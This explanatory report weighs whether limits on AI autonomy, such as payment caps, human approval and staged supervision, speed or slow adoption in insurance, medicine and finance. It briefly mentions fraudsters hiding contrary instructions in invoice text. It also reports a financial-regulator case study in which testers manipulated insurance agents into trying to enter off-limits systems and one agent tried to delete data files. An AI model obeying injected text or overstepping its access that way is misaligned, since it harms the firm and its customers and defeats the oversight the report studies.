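# Whether limits on AI autonomy speed or slow adoption in regulated industries

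## Kinds of limits and the three decisions that make up adoption

Regulated industries such as medicine, finance, law and transport seldom let an AI system act on its own. Regulators, or the firms that run the system, explicitly restrict it to a short list of actions, require a person to approve each action, or loosen supervision as the system proves reliable. Some people think these limits speed adoption by earning the trust that approval and use depend on, while others think they slow it by adding cost and delaying benefits the AI could already deliver.

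Suppose an insurer builds an AI agent (a language model that can act through software tools) to handle claims on home-contents policies. A customer whose kitchen has flooded uploads photographs and a repair invoice. The agent reads them, checks the policy, looks for signs of fraud, works out what the insurer owes and pays it. With no limits, it does this for every claim, whatever the size, without anyone at the insurer checking its work.

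### The claims agent under five limits

A scope limit restricts what the AI may do, whether or not a person is supervising it. The insurer might let the agent handle only claims for water damage and spoiled food, cap its payments at $500 and forbid it to refuse a claim. A claim for a stolen necklace would then go to a human claims handler.

Prior approval requires a human to authorise an action before it takes effect. For example, the agent prepares the whole file and recommends paying $320, but the payment doesn't go out until a handler clicks "approve".

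With escalation, the agent hands a case to a human when it meets preset conditions, for example when the invoice predates the flood or the agent's confidence in its reading of a document falls below 90%. The agent processes all other claims without pausing.

In after-the-fact review, humans check all or a sample of the agent's actions after they take effect. For example, the agent makes payments immediately, and on Friday an auditor checks one in ten. An auditor who finds a mistake can only try to repair it, so this kind of review suits actions that the firm can reverse.

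Staged autonomy ties the amount of supervision to performance. For its first 300 claims, the agent works under prior approval. If handlers agree with at least 97% of its recommendations, the insurer moves it to weekly review of payments already made, and later to a monthly sample. If they agree less often, it stays under prior approval.

Real products combine these limits. In Australia, the insurer Allianz runs Project Nemo, which uses seven AI agents for food-spoilage claims under AUD 500. This limits the scope and also requires prior approval, because a human makes every payout decision, according to Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing*. For German pet insurance, Allianz relies on escalation. Claims on which the system is uncertain go to human experts, and software handled 49.7% of claims from start to finish in 2025, according to Allianz's *For People.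 For Pets. For Trust*. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, describes a staged product from the company Doctronic, an AI that renews prescriptions from a list of 190 medications. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, then a random 10% after that.

Allianz applies the phrase "human in the loop" to all its AI, including the AI that processes pet claims no person handles. The phrase commonly covers any arrangement in which a person takes part in individual AI decisions, but Allianz also uses it for people who monitor a system and can step in. It is therefore of little use unless the kind of supervision is specified.

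### How software holds an agent to its limits

Scope limits consist of lists and permissions. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a design in which each agent's configuration lists its permitted tools and the model never sees any others. A claims agent without a "refuse claim" tool cannot refuse a claim. Permissions also separate reading from writing, so the agent can look up a policy but cannot alter it.

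For value caps, *RATION* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may access, expresses a user's constraints in three forms: the values allowed in a given field, the largest number allowed in one action, and the largest total allowed across actions. The claims agent, for example, might be allowed to pay only the policyholder's own account, with limits of $500 per payment and $50,000 per day. With only a per-payment limit, an agent barred from paying $5,000 at once could still pay it in ten payments of $500.

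Where a limit is enforced also matters. If an insurer writes "never pay more than $500" into an agent's instructions, the model can misread them, or a fraudster can hide contrary ones in the text of an invoice. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for telecoms and digital media, advises firms in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to block the forbidden action in the surrounding software instead. One case study in the framework describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use and a ceiling on the bank transfer. Secure hardware then checks every action against those terms, and blocks and logs any that fall outside them.

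Many systems are looser than that. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 systems, most of them research proposals, that let users set an agent's permissions. Twelve enforced the permissions deterministically, by ordinary code or by asking the user. Others relied at least partly on another AI model to judge whether an action complied. The five commercial agents they tried tended either to ask for approval frequently or to use automatic review that the user had little control over.

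Prior approval requires a queue in which the software holds each proposed action, shows a reviewer a summary of the case for it, and releases it if the reviewer approves. In Project Nemo, one of the seven agents exists to write that summary. IMDA recommends keeping requests short, making the risk clear, and refusing by default when no reviewer can be reached. Prior approval is weakest when there are many requests, because people who face too many prompts tend to grant more than they should, as Michael and Roesner note from earlier research on permissions.

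After-the-fact review depends on logs that record what the agent did and on what grounds. Logs can cover the reviewers too. IMDA suggests tracking how often humans overrule the agent and how long they take, since a low overrule rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. (It may also be a sign that the agent is usually right, and the rate alone cannot tell the two apart.)

### Scope is one dial and supervision another

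*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of automation from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea equipment to the SAE levels of driving automation, now a basis for regulating self-driving vehicles. A single scale ranks AIs only by how much freedom they have, which hides a distinction that is useful here.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates an agent's "agency", which depends on the tools it has, from its "autonomy", the extent to which its designers let it run without the user. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. IMDA makes nearly the same distinction between "action-space" and "autonomy". Feng and colleagues add that autonomy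 is a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before every step still has little autonomy. A better model therefore does not loosen a limit unless somebody decides to loosen it.

Prior approval and scope limits have different drawbacks. If the insurer receives 10,000 claims a month and a handler needs four minutes to approve each one, prior approval of every claim takes about 667 hours a month, the work of four or five full-time staff, and the hours grow with each claim the agent takes on. A scope limit that allows the agent only 3,000 of those claims needs no reviewers, but the other 7,000 customers get no benefit from the agent. Customers may also respond differently to hearing that a person checks every decision than to hearing that the AI handles only small claims. Because of these differences, evidence about one kind of limit may not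 apply to the other.

### What makes an industry regulated

The regulated industries in this report each have most of these four features: people or firms need a licence to do the work, some products need approval before sale, a named professional or firm is personally responsible for harm, and an authority can inspect the records.

Utah combines several kinds of limits in its arrangements for AI in medicine. The state runs a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that relaxes rules for a named product for a limited time under the regulator's supervision. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks, and lasts at most 12 months at first, with up to two extensions. The agency that regulates the profession must sign the agreement as well as the office. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name.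 The company must carry malpractice insurance or bear the risk itself, and the office audits it while the agreement runs. Audits are starting in insurance too, where regulators in 12 US states are piloting a tool to assess how insurers use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*.

Someone can block the claims agent before launch, and someone must answer for its mistakes afterwards. A limit may therefore affect adoption even if it doesn't make the agent more accurate. Prior approval, for instance, puts a handler's name on every payment, which may be what the regulator or the insurer's lawyers wanted.

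### Authorisation, deployment and use

"Adoption" covers three decisions by different people: the regulator permits the system (authorisation), the institution installs it (deployment), and staff or customers come to rely on it (use). The gaps between them can be wide. Fichman and Kemerer (1999) observed that firms may acquire a new information technology widely but deploy it sparsely, so the measured pattern of adoption depends on which event the researcher counts. They called the difference an "assimilation gap". Their definition, quoted in Swanson's review of such research, allows for a gap between any two events in the process.

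Because the decisions are separate, one limit can speed one of them and slow another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the regulator clears the claims agent in four months if a human approves every payment and in twelve months if nobody does. The insurer needs six months to hire reviewers and build the approval queue, but only one month to install the unsupervised version. The supervised agent therefore goes live in month 10 and the unsupervised one in month 13. When the storms come, the queue backs up and handlers go back to settling claims by hand. The supervised agent then handles 3,000 claims a month, while the unsupervised one would have handled 8,000.

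The limit has sped authorisation by eight months, slowed deployment by five and cut use by more than half. The supervised agent therefore launches earlier, and its total of claims handled stays ahead until about month 15, when the unsupervised agent would have overtaken it. Different numbers would change these results, and if the regulator would never have cleared the unsupervised agent, the supervised one would stay ahead on both measures. A scope limit could fail at the deployment stage. For example, a $500 cap might satisfy the regulator but leave too few claims to repay the cost of installing the system.

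Real cases rarely include a version without limits for comparison. Allianz took Project Nemo live in under 100 days and reports an 80% cut in processing and settlement time. The agents finish their part within five minutes of filing, but the whole claim still takes from a few hours to a day. Some of the remaining time may be spent waiting for a human decision, but Allianz gives no breakdown. Nemo shows that a tightly limited product can deploy fast, but without an unrestricted version to compare, we can't tell whether the limits sped up or slowed its deployment.

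### What would count as evidence

A limit sped up adoption if adoption would have been slower without it. Each of the three adoption decisions needs its own measure.

| Decision | Who makes it | What to measure for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Regulator | Months from application to permission; share of applications granted |
| Deployment | Insurer | Months from permission to first live claim; share of permitted insurers that install it |
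| Use | Handlers and customers | Share of all claims, and of eligible claims, that go through the agent; how often people ask for a human instead |

Use should be measured as a share of both eligible work and all work, because a narrow scope limit can make the first share high even when the second is low. If only a tenth of claims are eligible, an agent that handles 90% of eligible claims handles 9% of all claims.

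The cleanest test would give every branch of the insurer the same agent and randomly assign each branch to prior approval or after-the-fact review. That works for studying use and perhaps deployment, but regulators seldom grant permissions at random. A sudden rule change can substitute for an experiment if a similar region kept the old rule. A cap on what the agent may pay can also substitute for one, because claims just below and just above it, such as $490 and $510, are much alike except that the agent may pay only the smaller one.

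Comparing products that have tight limits with products that have loose ones is misleading, because riskier products get tighter limits. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and how feasible human oversight was. Its agent resolves password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the riskiest 10%. Regulators also set limits according to risk. The Utah Office of AI Policy becomes less willing to test a use as the potential harm from a wrong answer gets larger and harder to reverse. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the Financial Stability Board, which sets standards for financial regulation worldwide, wants more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses.

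The resulting error can be large enough to reverse the answer. Suppose that, without prior approval, handlers would send 80% of water-damage claims through the agent but only 30% of injury claims, where mistakes do more harm. Suppose also that prior approval reassures them and raises use by 10 percentage points for either type, but the insurer requires it only for injury claims, for the same reason. Use is then 80% without the limit and 40% with it. The limit appears to reduce use by 40 points, but it actually raised use by 10 for injury claims, which would otherwise have been 50 points below water-damage claims.

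Staged autonomy also makes close supervision appear to discourage use more than it does. Agents reach the lightly supervised stage by performing well, so heavy use at that stage partly reflects their quality. A comparison of products already on the market also leaves out those that regulators rejected for lacking limits and those whose developers never applied because of the limits.

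## The arguments that limits speed or slow adoption

American doctors argued publicly in August 2026 over human supervision of medical AI. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, says physicians "have to be in the loop". *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece in the journal JAMA by the health-policy scholar Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and others, argues that AI alone will probably outdo both doctors and AI-assisted doctors at mental tasks such as diagnosis, and that people who step in to correct it are likely to make care worse. In April Emanuel had co-written a plan to license medical AI that begins with a supervised period, which is compatible with the JAMA piece because a person can support a limit at first and still object to keeping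 it.

### How limits could speed adoption

A limit caps the harm an error can do, so a regulator can approve a product with less evidence. Suppose the claims agent's regulator will tolerate losses of $5,000 a month on 1,000 claims. If no mistake can cost more than $500, the regulator only needs to know that the agent errs on fewer than 1% of claims. If a mistake can cost $50,000, the error rate has to be below 0.01%, which takes far longer to establish.

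Economists have built formal models of versions of this argument. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) consider a developer who is more optimistic about an AI's harms than society is, and a regulator who can't observe how optimistic. Taxes on harm fail because the regulator would have to know the developer's beliefs to set them correctly. Under the best policy in their model, the regulator either permits full release or first requires a test on a limited number of users. After a test, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to widen the release or withdraw the product. The chance that a test produces an answer is (µ/κ)^α, where µ is the number of test users, κ is the number that would make an answer certain, and α is below 1. If α is 0.5, testing on a quarter of the users needed for certainty gives a 50% chance of an answer, so a small release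 can provide a lot of information relative to the number of people it exposes.

Guerreiro and colleagues find testing valuable when the regulator can reverse a release. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, assume that a release cannot be reversed, and still recommend starting small. Their regulator caps how far the firm may scale up and adjusts the cap as use and time reveal more about the dangers. This policy gives society the best guaranteed result whatever the firm learns privately. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) similarly concludes that a sandbox's boundaries should change only when the regulator's beliefs change. Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare approval before release with later withdrawal and with liability, and conclude that a regulator who requires approval should be lenient.

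These results describe what an ideal regulator should do, and real regulators may be slower or more timid. Not all such models favour a small start. Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by the economist Joshua Gans in which the chance to learn from use justifies faster diffusion, as long as adoption is reversible.

Limits can also settle who is responsible for a mistake. In *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare*, Omaar (2026) points out that most US pharmacy laws assume a physician personally approves every prescription renewal, so a pharmacist who relied on an AI's approval could be breaking them. Under its agreement with Doctronic, Utah promises not to pursue pharmacists or physicians who rely on the AI within agreed bounds. Omaar, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that this lets clinicians who would otherwise fear for their licences take part.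 Eric Bressman and colleagues would go further and shift liability as autonomy grows. Their licensing proposal, as summarised by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, would make the supervising clinician and the hospital liable for an AI on a restricted licence, and developers liable for one that works more freely.

But naming a responsible person doesn't give that person control. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for workers who take the blame when a system fails. Liability under Utah's arrangement isn't entirely clear either. Doctronic has to carry insurance, but according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), its terms of service disclaim liability for the system.

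Supervised use also produces a record that could justify wider permission. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) sets out the principle that medical AI should gain authority only as evidence accumulates. The licensing plan that Emanuel wrote with Alon Bergman and Robert Wachter gives more specific steps. Bergman told Penn LDI that an AI meant for a rural clinic would first have to match the median human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. Only after both steps would it receive a licence, renewable every year or two, for a defined scope, which might include taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing.

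The value of the record depends on who keeps it. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) supports licensing but calls Utah's approach flawed, because companies define their own benchmarks and deploy first while promising to study performance later. Stanford Law School adds that Utah's pilot began with no plan for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own. Regulators elsewhere would then have little evidence to judge the product by, even if it worked well.

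### How limits could slow adoption

Human review can use up much of what automation saves. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that oversight often makes up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, against 20 to 25% for the AI's computation. At those shares, halving the price of computation while review stays the same cuts variable costs by little more than a tenth, whereas halving the cost of oversight cuts them by over a third. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites the estimate in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* and argues that banks should reserve human judgment for cases such as suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new counterparty.

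A figure in the same McKinsey article supports the other side. In its illustration, the full cost of opening a customer's account, including the teams that oversee the agents, could fall from $50–150 to $10–30. Review accounts for a large share of the remaining cost, but the bank would still save substantially.

Even when AI saves doctors more time than they spend reviewing its work, required review limits how many patients they can treat. Suppose AI assistance lets a doctor see 30 patients a day instead of 20. A clinic with two doctors can then treat 60 patients a day, however many copies of the AI it runs, and a clinic that has lost its doctors can treat none. Bergman, whose own plan starts with supervision, made this argument to Penn LDI, saying that only AI that works with little or no supervision can make up a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians.

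Reviewers who try to keep pace may stop reviewing meaningfully. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how people over-trust the output, lose their own understanding of the task, and tire until they approve by reflex. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second can be less safe because every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. This result comes from modelling rather than a study of people at work, and it supports choosing which actions to escalate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds several recent sources moving toward graduated autonomy, in which operators choose the kind of oversight based on the task's length and stakes.

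Emanuel's objection would hold even for a fresh and unhurried reviewer. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports Emanuel's view that the better the AI gets, the more likely a doctor's correction is to be a mistake. A reviewer who is valuable early on can therefore become harmful as the AI improves. Suppose a doctor wrongly overrules 0.5% of an AI's correct answers. If the AI makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases and the doctor catches only half of them, the total still falls to about 55. If the AI makes only one mistake in 1,000 cases, the total rises to about five, even if the doctor catches that one.

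Whether medical AI has reached that point is disputed. The cardiologist Eric Topol replied that the claim "remains unproven" because the studies used simulated cases. Vinod Khosla and his son Neal, two of the JAMA authors, have a stake in the answer, since Vinod was an early investor in OpenAI and Neal runs a virtual primary care company. Emanuel agrees that too few studies took place in real clinics, which he blames on a lack of rules for approval, liability and payment. A supervised release is one way to run studies in real clinics.

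Another objection is that supervision can create unwarranted trust. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes two hypothetical hospitals that plan treatments with the same AI, DocBot. One applies the plans automatically, while the other has doctors review them. Patients may trust the second hospital more even if its doctors can't tell good plans from bad ones or have no authority to change them. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports a similar concern from the law professor Nicholson Price, who expects rushed clinicians to go along with the AI too readily. On this view, limits do speed adoption, but the product patients adopt is no safer. If its errors later came to light, patients might stop trusting supervised products too.

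### A 36-month comparison

Invented numbers help show how the disagreement depends on how much benefit the limits remove, how much sooner they bring approval, and whether the regulator later lifts them. Suppose a company must choose which version of a product to submit, and we count the benefits over 36 months. The unrestricted version is worth 10 a month, after subtracting harm and running costs. The regulator approves it in month 24, so it yields 12 × 10 = 120. The limited version is worth 4 a month, but the regulator approves it in month 6, so it also yields 30 × 4 = 120. If the regulator lifts the limits in month 18, the limited version yields 12 × 4 = 48 before that and 18 × 10 = 180 afterwards, for a total of 228.

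| What changes | Unrestricted | Limited, limits stay | Limited, limits lift in month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | 120 | 228 |
| Unrestricted approval comes in month 12 | 240 | 120 | 228 |
| Unrestricted approval comes in month 30 | 60 | 120 | 228 |
| Limited approval comes in month 12 | 120 | 96 | 204 |
| Limited version is worth 2 a month | 120 | 60 | 204 |
| Limited version is worth 6 a month | 120 | 180 | 252 |
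| The count runs for 60 months | 360 | 216 | 468 |

The unrestricted version has 12 months on the market and the limited one has 30, a ratio of 0.4. If the limits stay, the limited version delivers more total value as long as it provides more than 40% of the full monthly value. A scope limit that excludes most of the useful work would put it below that threshold, and a very slow regulator would lower the threshold.

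If the limits can be lifted, when that happens matters more than how much value the limited stage produces. Each month of delay reduces the total value by 6. Even a limited version that produced nothing at first would yield 180 if its limits were lifted in month 18. High review costs are therefore a strong objection to permanent supervision, but a weak one to a short supervised stage that brings full permission sooner.

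Some firms would start small even without limits on AI autonomy. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) describes a pilot as a trade-off in which the firm gives up operating value now to learn how the technology works in its own organisation. Greater uncertainty about how AI will develop makes piloting or waiting more valuable relative to full deployment, because a firm that hasn't committed can still choose a better system later. Such a firm loses less from a limit than the table implies.

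Permanent limits look harmless over 36 months, but over 60 months the limited version yields 216 and the unrestricted one 360. If the company doesn't know whether its limits will lift in month 18 or never, the limited version's expected value over 60 months is 216 plus 252 times the probability that they lift. This exceeds 360 only if the probability is above 57%. These comparisons assume that a company that accepts limited approval gives up unrestricted approval in month 24. If it could pursue both, it would gain 72 from the limited version while it waited and lose nothing afterwards. The case against limits is therefore strongest if accepting limited approval makes full approval less likely.

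### Why temporary limits might stay

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024), a law professor at the University of San Diego, gives psychological reasons to expect this. Lobel argues that lawmakers judge AI by its failures alone instead of comparing it with the people who do the work now. People also favour whatever is already in place and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Once a human reviews every prescription or payment, removing the reviewer feels like a loss.

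Some people also defend limits as a way to protect jobs. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill requiring human safety operators in self-driving trucks. Supporters said it would improve safety and protect the jobs of the state's 60,000 truckers. Lobel wants to treat safety and jobs as separate questions. The distinction matters for staged autonomy because a good safety record can resolve concerns about crashes but not concerns about jobs.

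Boston city councillors proposed a similar limit in 2025. According to Bloomberg's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025), their ordinance would bar robotaxis until the city had studied how they would affect drivers' jobs and set permit requirements, and would still require a human safety operator after that. Its sponsors said drivers' jobs needed protecting, Reason (2025) reported, and the committee advising the mayor on whether to allow the cars would include the Teamsters and a union of app drivers.

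Many people who campaign for human review want it to be permanent. Khan writes that unions and labour advocates want these provisions "enshrined in law" as protection against job loss. A Washington State law now requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit, and an Illinois bill would bar AI from certain nursing tasks, such as triage and discharge decisions. Only a legislature can repeal a statute, so such requirements would be harder to loosen than conditions in an agency's own agreement with a company, which the agency can change itself.

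Limits can also persist when no one defends them. According to a summary of the JAMA piece by epocrates, a medical reference service, US medical payment systems have no category for care without a clinician, and regulation and liability assume a supervising human. A hospital that removed the reviewing clinician might have no way to bill for the visit.

The evidence that temporary limits become permanent is weaker than the arguments for expecting it. Governor Newsom vetoed California's truck bill in 2023 and a nearly identical one in 2024, so neither took effect. Lobel's example of a limit in force is the federal rule that drones stay within their operator's view. It shows that a limit can hold back a technology, but not that regulators had promised to lift it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that in their model the regulator never has reason to abandon a cap that is adjusted as evidence comes in.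 But their regulator cares only about society's net benefit and doesn't have to deal with unions, voters or billing codes.

Some critics fear that limits will loosen too soon. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" in pilots where people review only an initial batch of cases. Unlike most rules, Utah's sandbox agreements expire unless the state extends them, so if nobody acts, the permission ends along with its limits.

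### What a run of supervised cases can prove

If reviewers check n independent cases and the true error rate is p, the chance that they find no errors is (1 − p)^n. When they find none, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that result would occur only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n.

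Doctors check 250 cases at the start of Utah's Doctronic pilot. If they find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.2%, so there could still be as many as 120 errors in the next 10,000 renewals. For 1,250 cases without an error, the bound is 0.24%.

The same formula shows how much capping harm reduces the evidence an agent needs. The claims agent's regulator wanted an error rate below 1% with the $500 cap and below 0.01% when a mistake could cost $50,000. Meeting those standards takes 300 error-free cases with the cap and 30,000 without it. At 1,000 claims a month, the agent could complete 300 cases in about nine days and 30,000 in two and a half years.

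Many staged schemes require a minimum rate of agreement with the reviewer, rather than agreement in every case. If a reviewer agrees with the AI in 95 cases out of 100, the 95% interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 89% to 98%. A product can therefore pass a 95% threshold on 100 cases even if reviewers would disagree with it more than 10% of the time in the long run.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent and resemble future ones. If one faulty drug database affects 50 renewals, those renewals are closer to one test than to 50. If the first patients have simple conditions and later ones don't, good early results are weak evidence of the later error rate.

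Agreement is also an unreliable measure of accuracy, because reviewers can agree more often with an AI that makes more mistakes. Suppose one AI is wrong in 6% of cases, and its hurried reviewers catch a third of those mistakes and accept everything else. They agree with it 98% of the time. Another AI is wrong in 1% of cases. Its reviewers catch every mistake but wrongly overrule it in another 4% of cases, so they agree with it 95% of the time.

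Missed errors also weaken the evidence from a run of cases in which reviewers find no errors. If reviewers catch only a share d of the errors, the upper bound on the error rate after n such cases rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d). With d at one half, 250 such cases show only that the error rate is probably below 2.4%. A regulator can't estimate d from the agreement rate, but could estimate it by slipping cases with known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

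Even a perfect estimate of the error rate would leave out severity, because an agreement score gives a trivial disagreement about dosing the same weight as a missed drug interaction. The score can also miss harms entirely. If the AI renews a drug that has begun to damage a patient's kidneys and the doctor approves the renewal, the case counts as an agreement unless someone follows up with the patient.

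## What regulators require and what they let through

Accepting a limit can bring faster approval only if the product needs approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software that counts as a device, but some software does not need that review because it only advises a clinician. Banks and insurers need a licence to do business, but they seldom need a regulator's permission for each new AI system. Limits in finance therefore tend to add duties without speeding up approval.

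### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its final guidance on AI on October 15, 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the guidance's 12 voluntary practices, four on how a firm governs AI as a whole and eight on how it manages each system. Firms can do less if they are smaller or if their use of AI is lower-risk. The FSB can't require anyone to follow the practices, but national supervisors could still judge banks against them during inspections.

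The tenth practice in the June consultation draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) is human oversight, and the draft offers firms several ways to provide it. A person might approve every decision, which the draft suggests where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. A chatbot might answer routine questions and pass frustrated customers to staff. For agents that handle customers' money, the options include requiring human approval of transactions above a set value and keeping the agent off the payment system, so that a person has to execute each transfer. Firms can also stage an agent's autonomy by setting performance levels at which it moves from one kind of supervision to another.

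The final version is firmer about agents. CNA reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB lets each firm define those triggers, according to the Greek outlet Infocom. For the home-contents claims agent, an insurer might require approval for any payment above $500, any new bank account and any refusal. The agent would settle all other claims alone.

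The FSB attributed the change to feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks agents carry. In one of its case studies, reported by DIGIT, a large life insurer tested AI agents. Testers could manipulate the agents into trying to enter off-limits systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their human resources procedures to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns instead that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. It also warns that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

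That warning matters for staged autonomy. A claims handler who has settled 300 claims well is much the same worker the following week, but if a developer gives a claims agent a new tool, the agent's 300 error-free cases are weaker evidence of how it will handle the next one. An insurer that took the warning seriously would return the agent to closer supervision after each major change, so a firm that updates its agents often would benefit less from looser supervision.

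One part of the draft does describe limits that can help banks adopt AI. Banks often can't see how a vendor trained its model. If a bank can't get enough information, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) suggests extra testing, restricting the product to low-risk tasks at first, or stricter approval for certain actions. If none of these measures reduces the risk enough, the bank may decide not to use the product. A limit can therefore speed deployment by letting a bank try a product it would otherwise refuse, but it doesn't speed authorisation, because the bank makes that decision itself. The FSB calls these measures "sub-optimal" and expects closer supervision to be temporary in at least some cases. It links the end of such measures to concerns easing, but gives vendors no date or score to aim for.

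Supervision won't make up for a product's poor performance. In another of the FSB's cases, a large international bank postponed a machine-learning model for its trading business because the model didn't consistently outperform the existing one and because the new model's training data didn't represent the data it would be used on.

### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on October 7, 2026 that cover every financial institution and every form of AI. Firms have one year to meet the governance expectations and two years to meet the rest, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The consultation began in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, so the guidelines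 will take full effect almost three years after they were proposed, and banks can keep deploying AI in the meantime.

MAS expects more of firms when an AI failure could do more harm. Basic policies, such as a ban on entering client information, are enough for proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter controls. Firms must also consider the AI's autonomy when they assess its risk, so an insurer that limits its agent might get a lower risk rating and need less testing and monitoring. This benefit would be modest, and it would come from the insurer's own assessment rather than from a quicker decision by MAS.

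Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director at MAS, says that clearer rules let firms "innovate with confidence" while keeping customers' trust. This is close to the argument that limits speed adoption, but Ho attributes the benefit to clarity rather than restriction. A bank whose lawyers don't know what MAS will accept may delay a product, and a clear rule would end the delay even if it allowed full autonomy. Ho also leads the FSB's workstream on AI, according to the address on a letter from the trade association GFMA (2026), so the similarity between MAS's and the FSB's guidance is weak evidence that the two regulators reached the same view independently.

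The rules for agents are still unclear. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance would be useful. It already has a framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, which covers how firms can authorise, record and escalate an agent's actions while it works, Wei You Pan of MongoDB writes in The Business Times. When Pan asked a senior banker whether an agent's permissions could change while it was working, the banker said the question needed more analysis. Fixed limits may be easier for banks to operate than adaptive ones, even if adaptive limits would let them use more of the agent's abilities.

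### European banks, British firms and securities markets

Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority, which writes rules for banks in the EU, said in an interview that humans should check the results when AI assesses credit. She also said humans should check a long chain of AI steps at numerous points instead of only at the end (The Business Times, *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*).

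Early checks are useful because mistakes can become harder to see in later steps. Suppose an AI reads a mortgage applicant's payslips, calculates their income, scores them and proposes an interest rate. If it mistakes an annual bonus for monthly pay, a reviewer who is shown only the final offer sees a reasonable rate for someone very well paid. A check after the first step would catch the error. But if each check takes three minutes, checking all four steps takes 12 minutes per application, compared with three for checking only the offer.

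The EBA allows more automation in other tasks. Merkeviciute's colleague Alain Otaegui said banks may already automate identity checks and fraud detection to a high degree, as long as they keep at least some human supervision. Neither official offered banks faster approval in exchange for extra checks.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has no separate regime for AI. *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that existing FCA rules apply and that firms are responsible for what their AI does. The FCA doesn't prescribe one form of supervision for every firm, but it criticises firms whose inflexible automated services create barriers for vulnerable customers, in effect warning them against removing every way to reach a person.

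In November 2026 the FCA published 20 short case studies of good and poor practice, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). They draw partly on AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms test AI under real market conditions with support from FCA staff. A licensed firm can launch AI without joining the scheme, but joining could save time for a firm that would otherwise wait until it knew what the FCA might object to.

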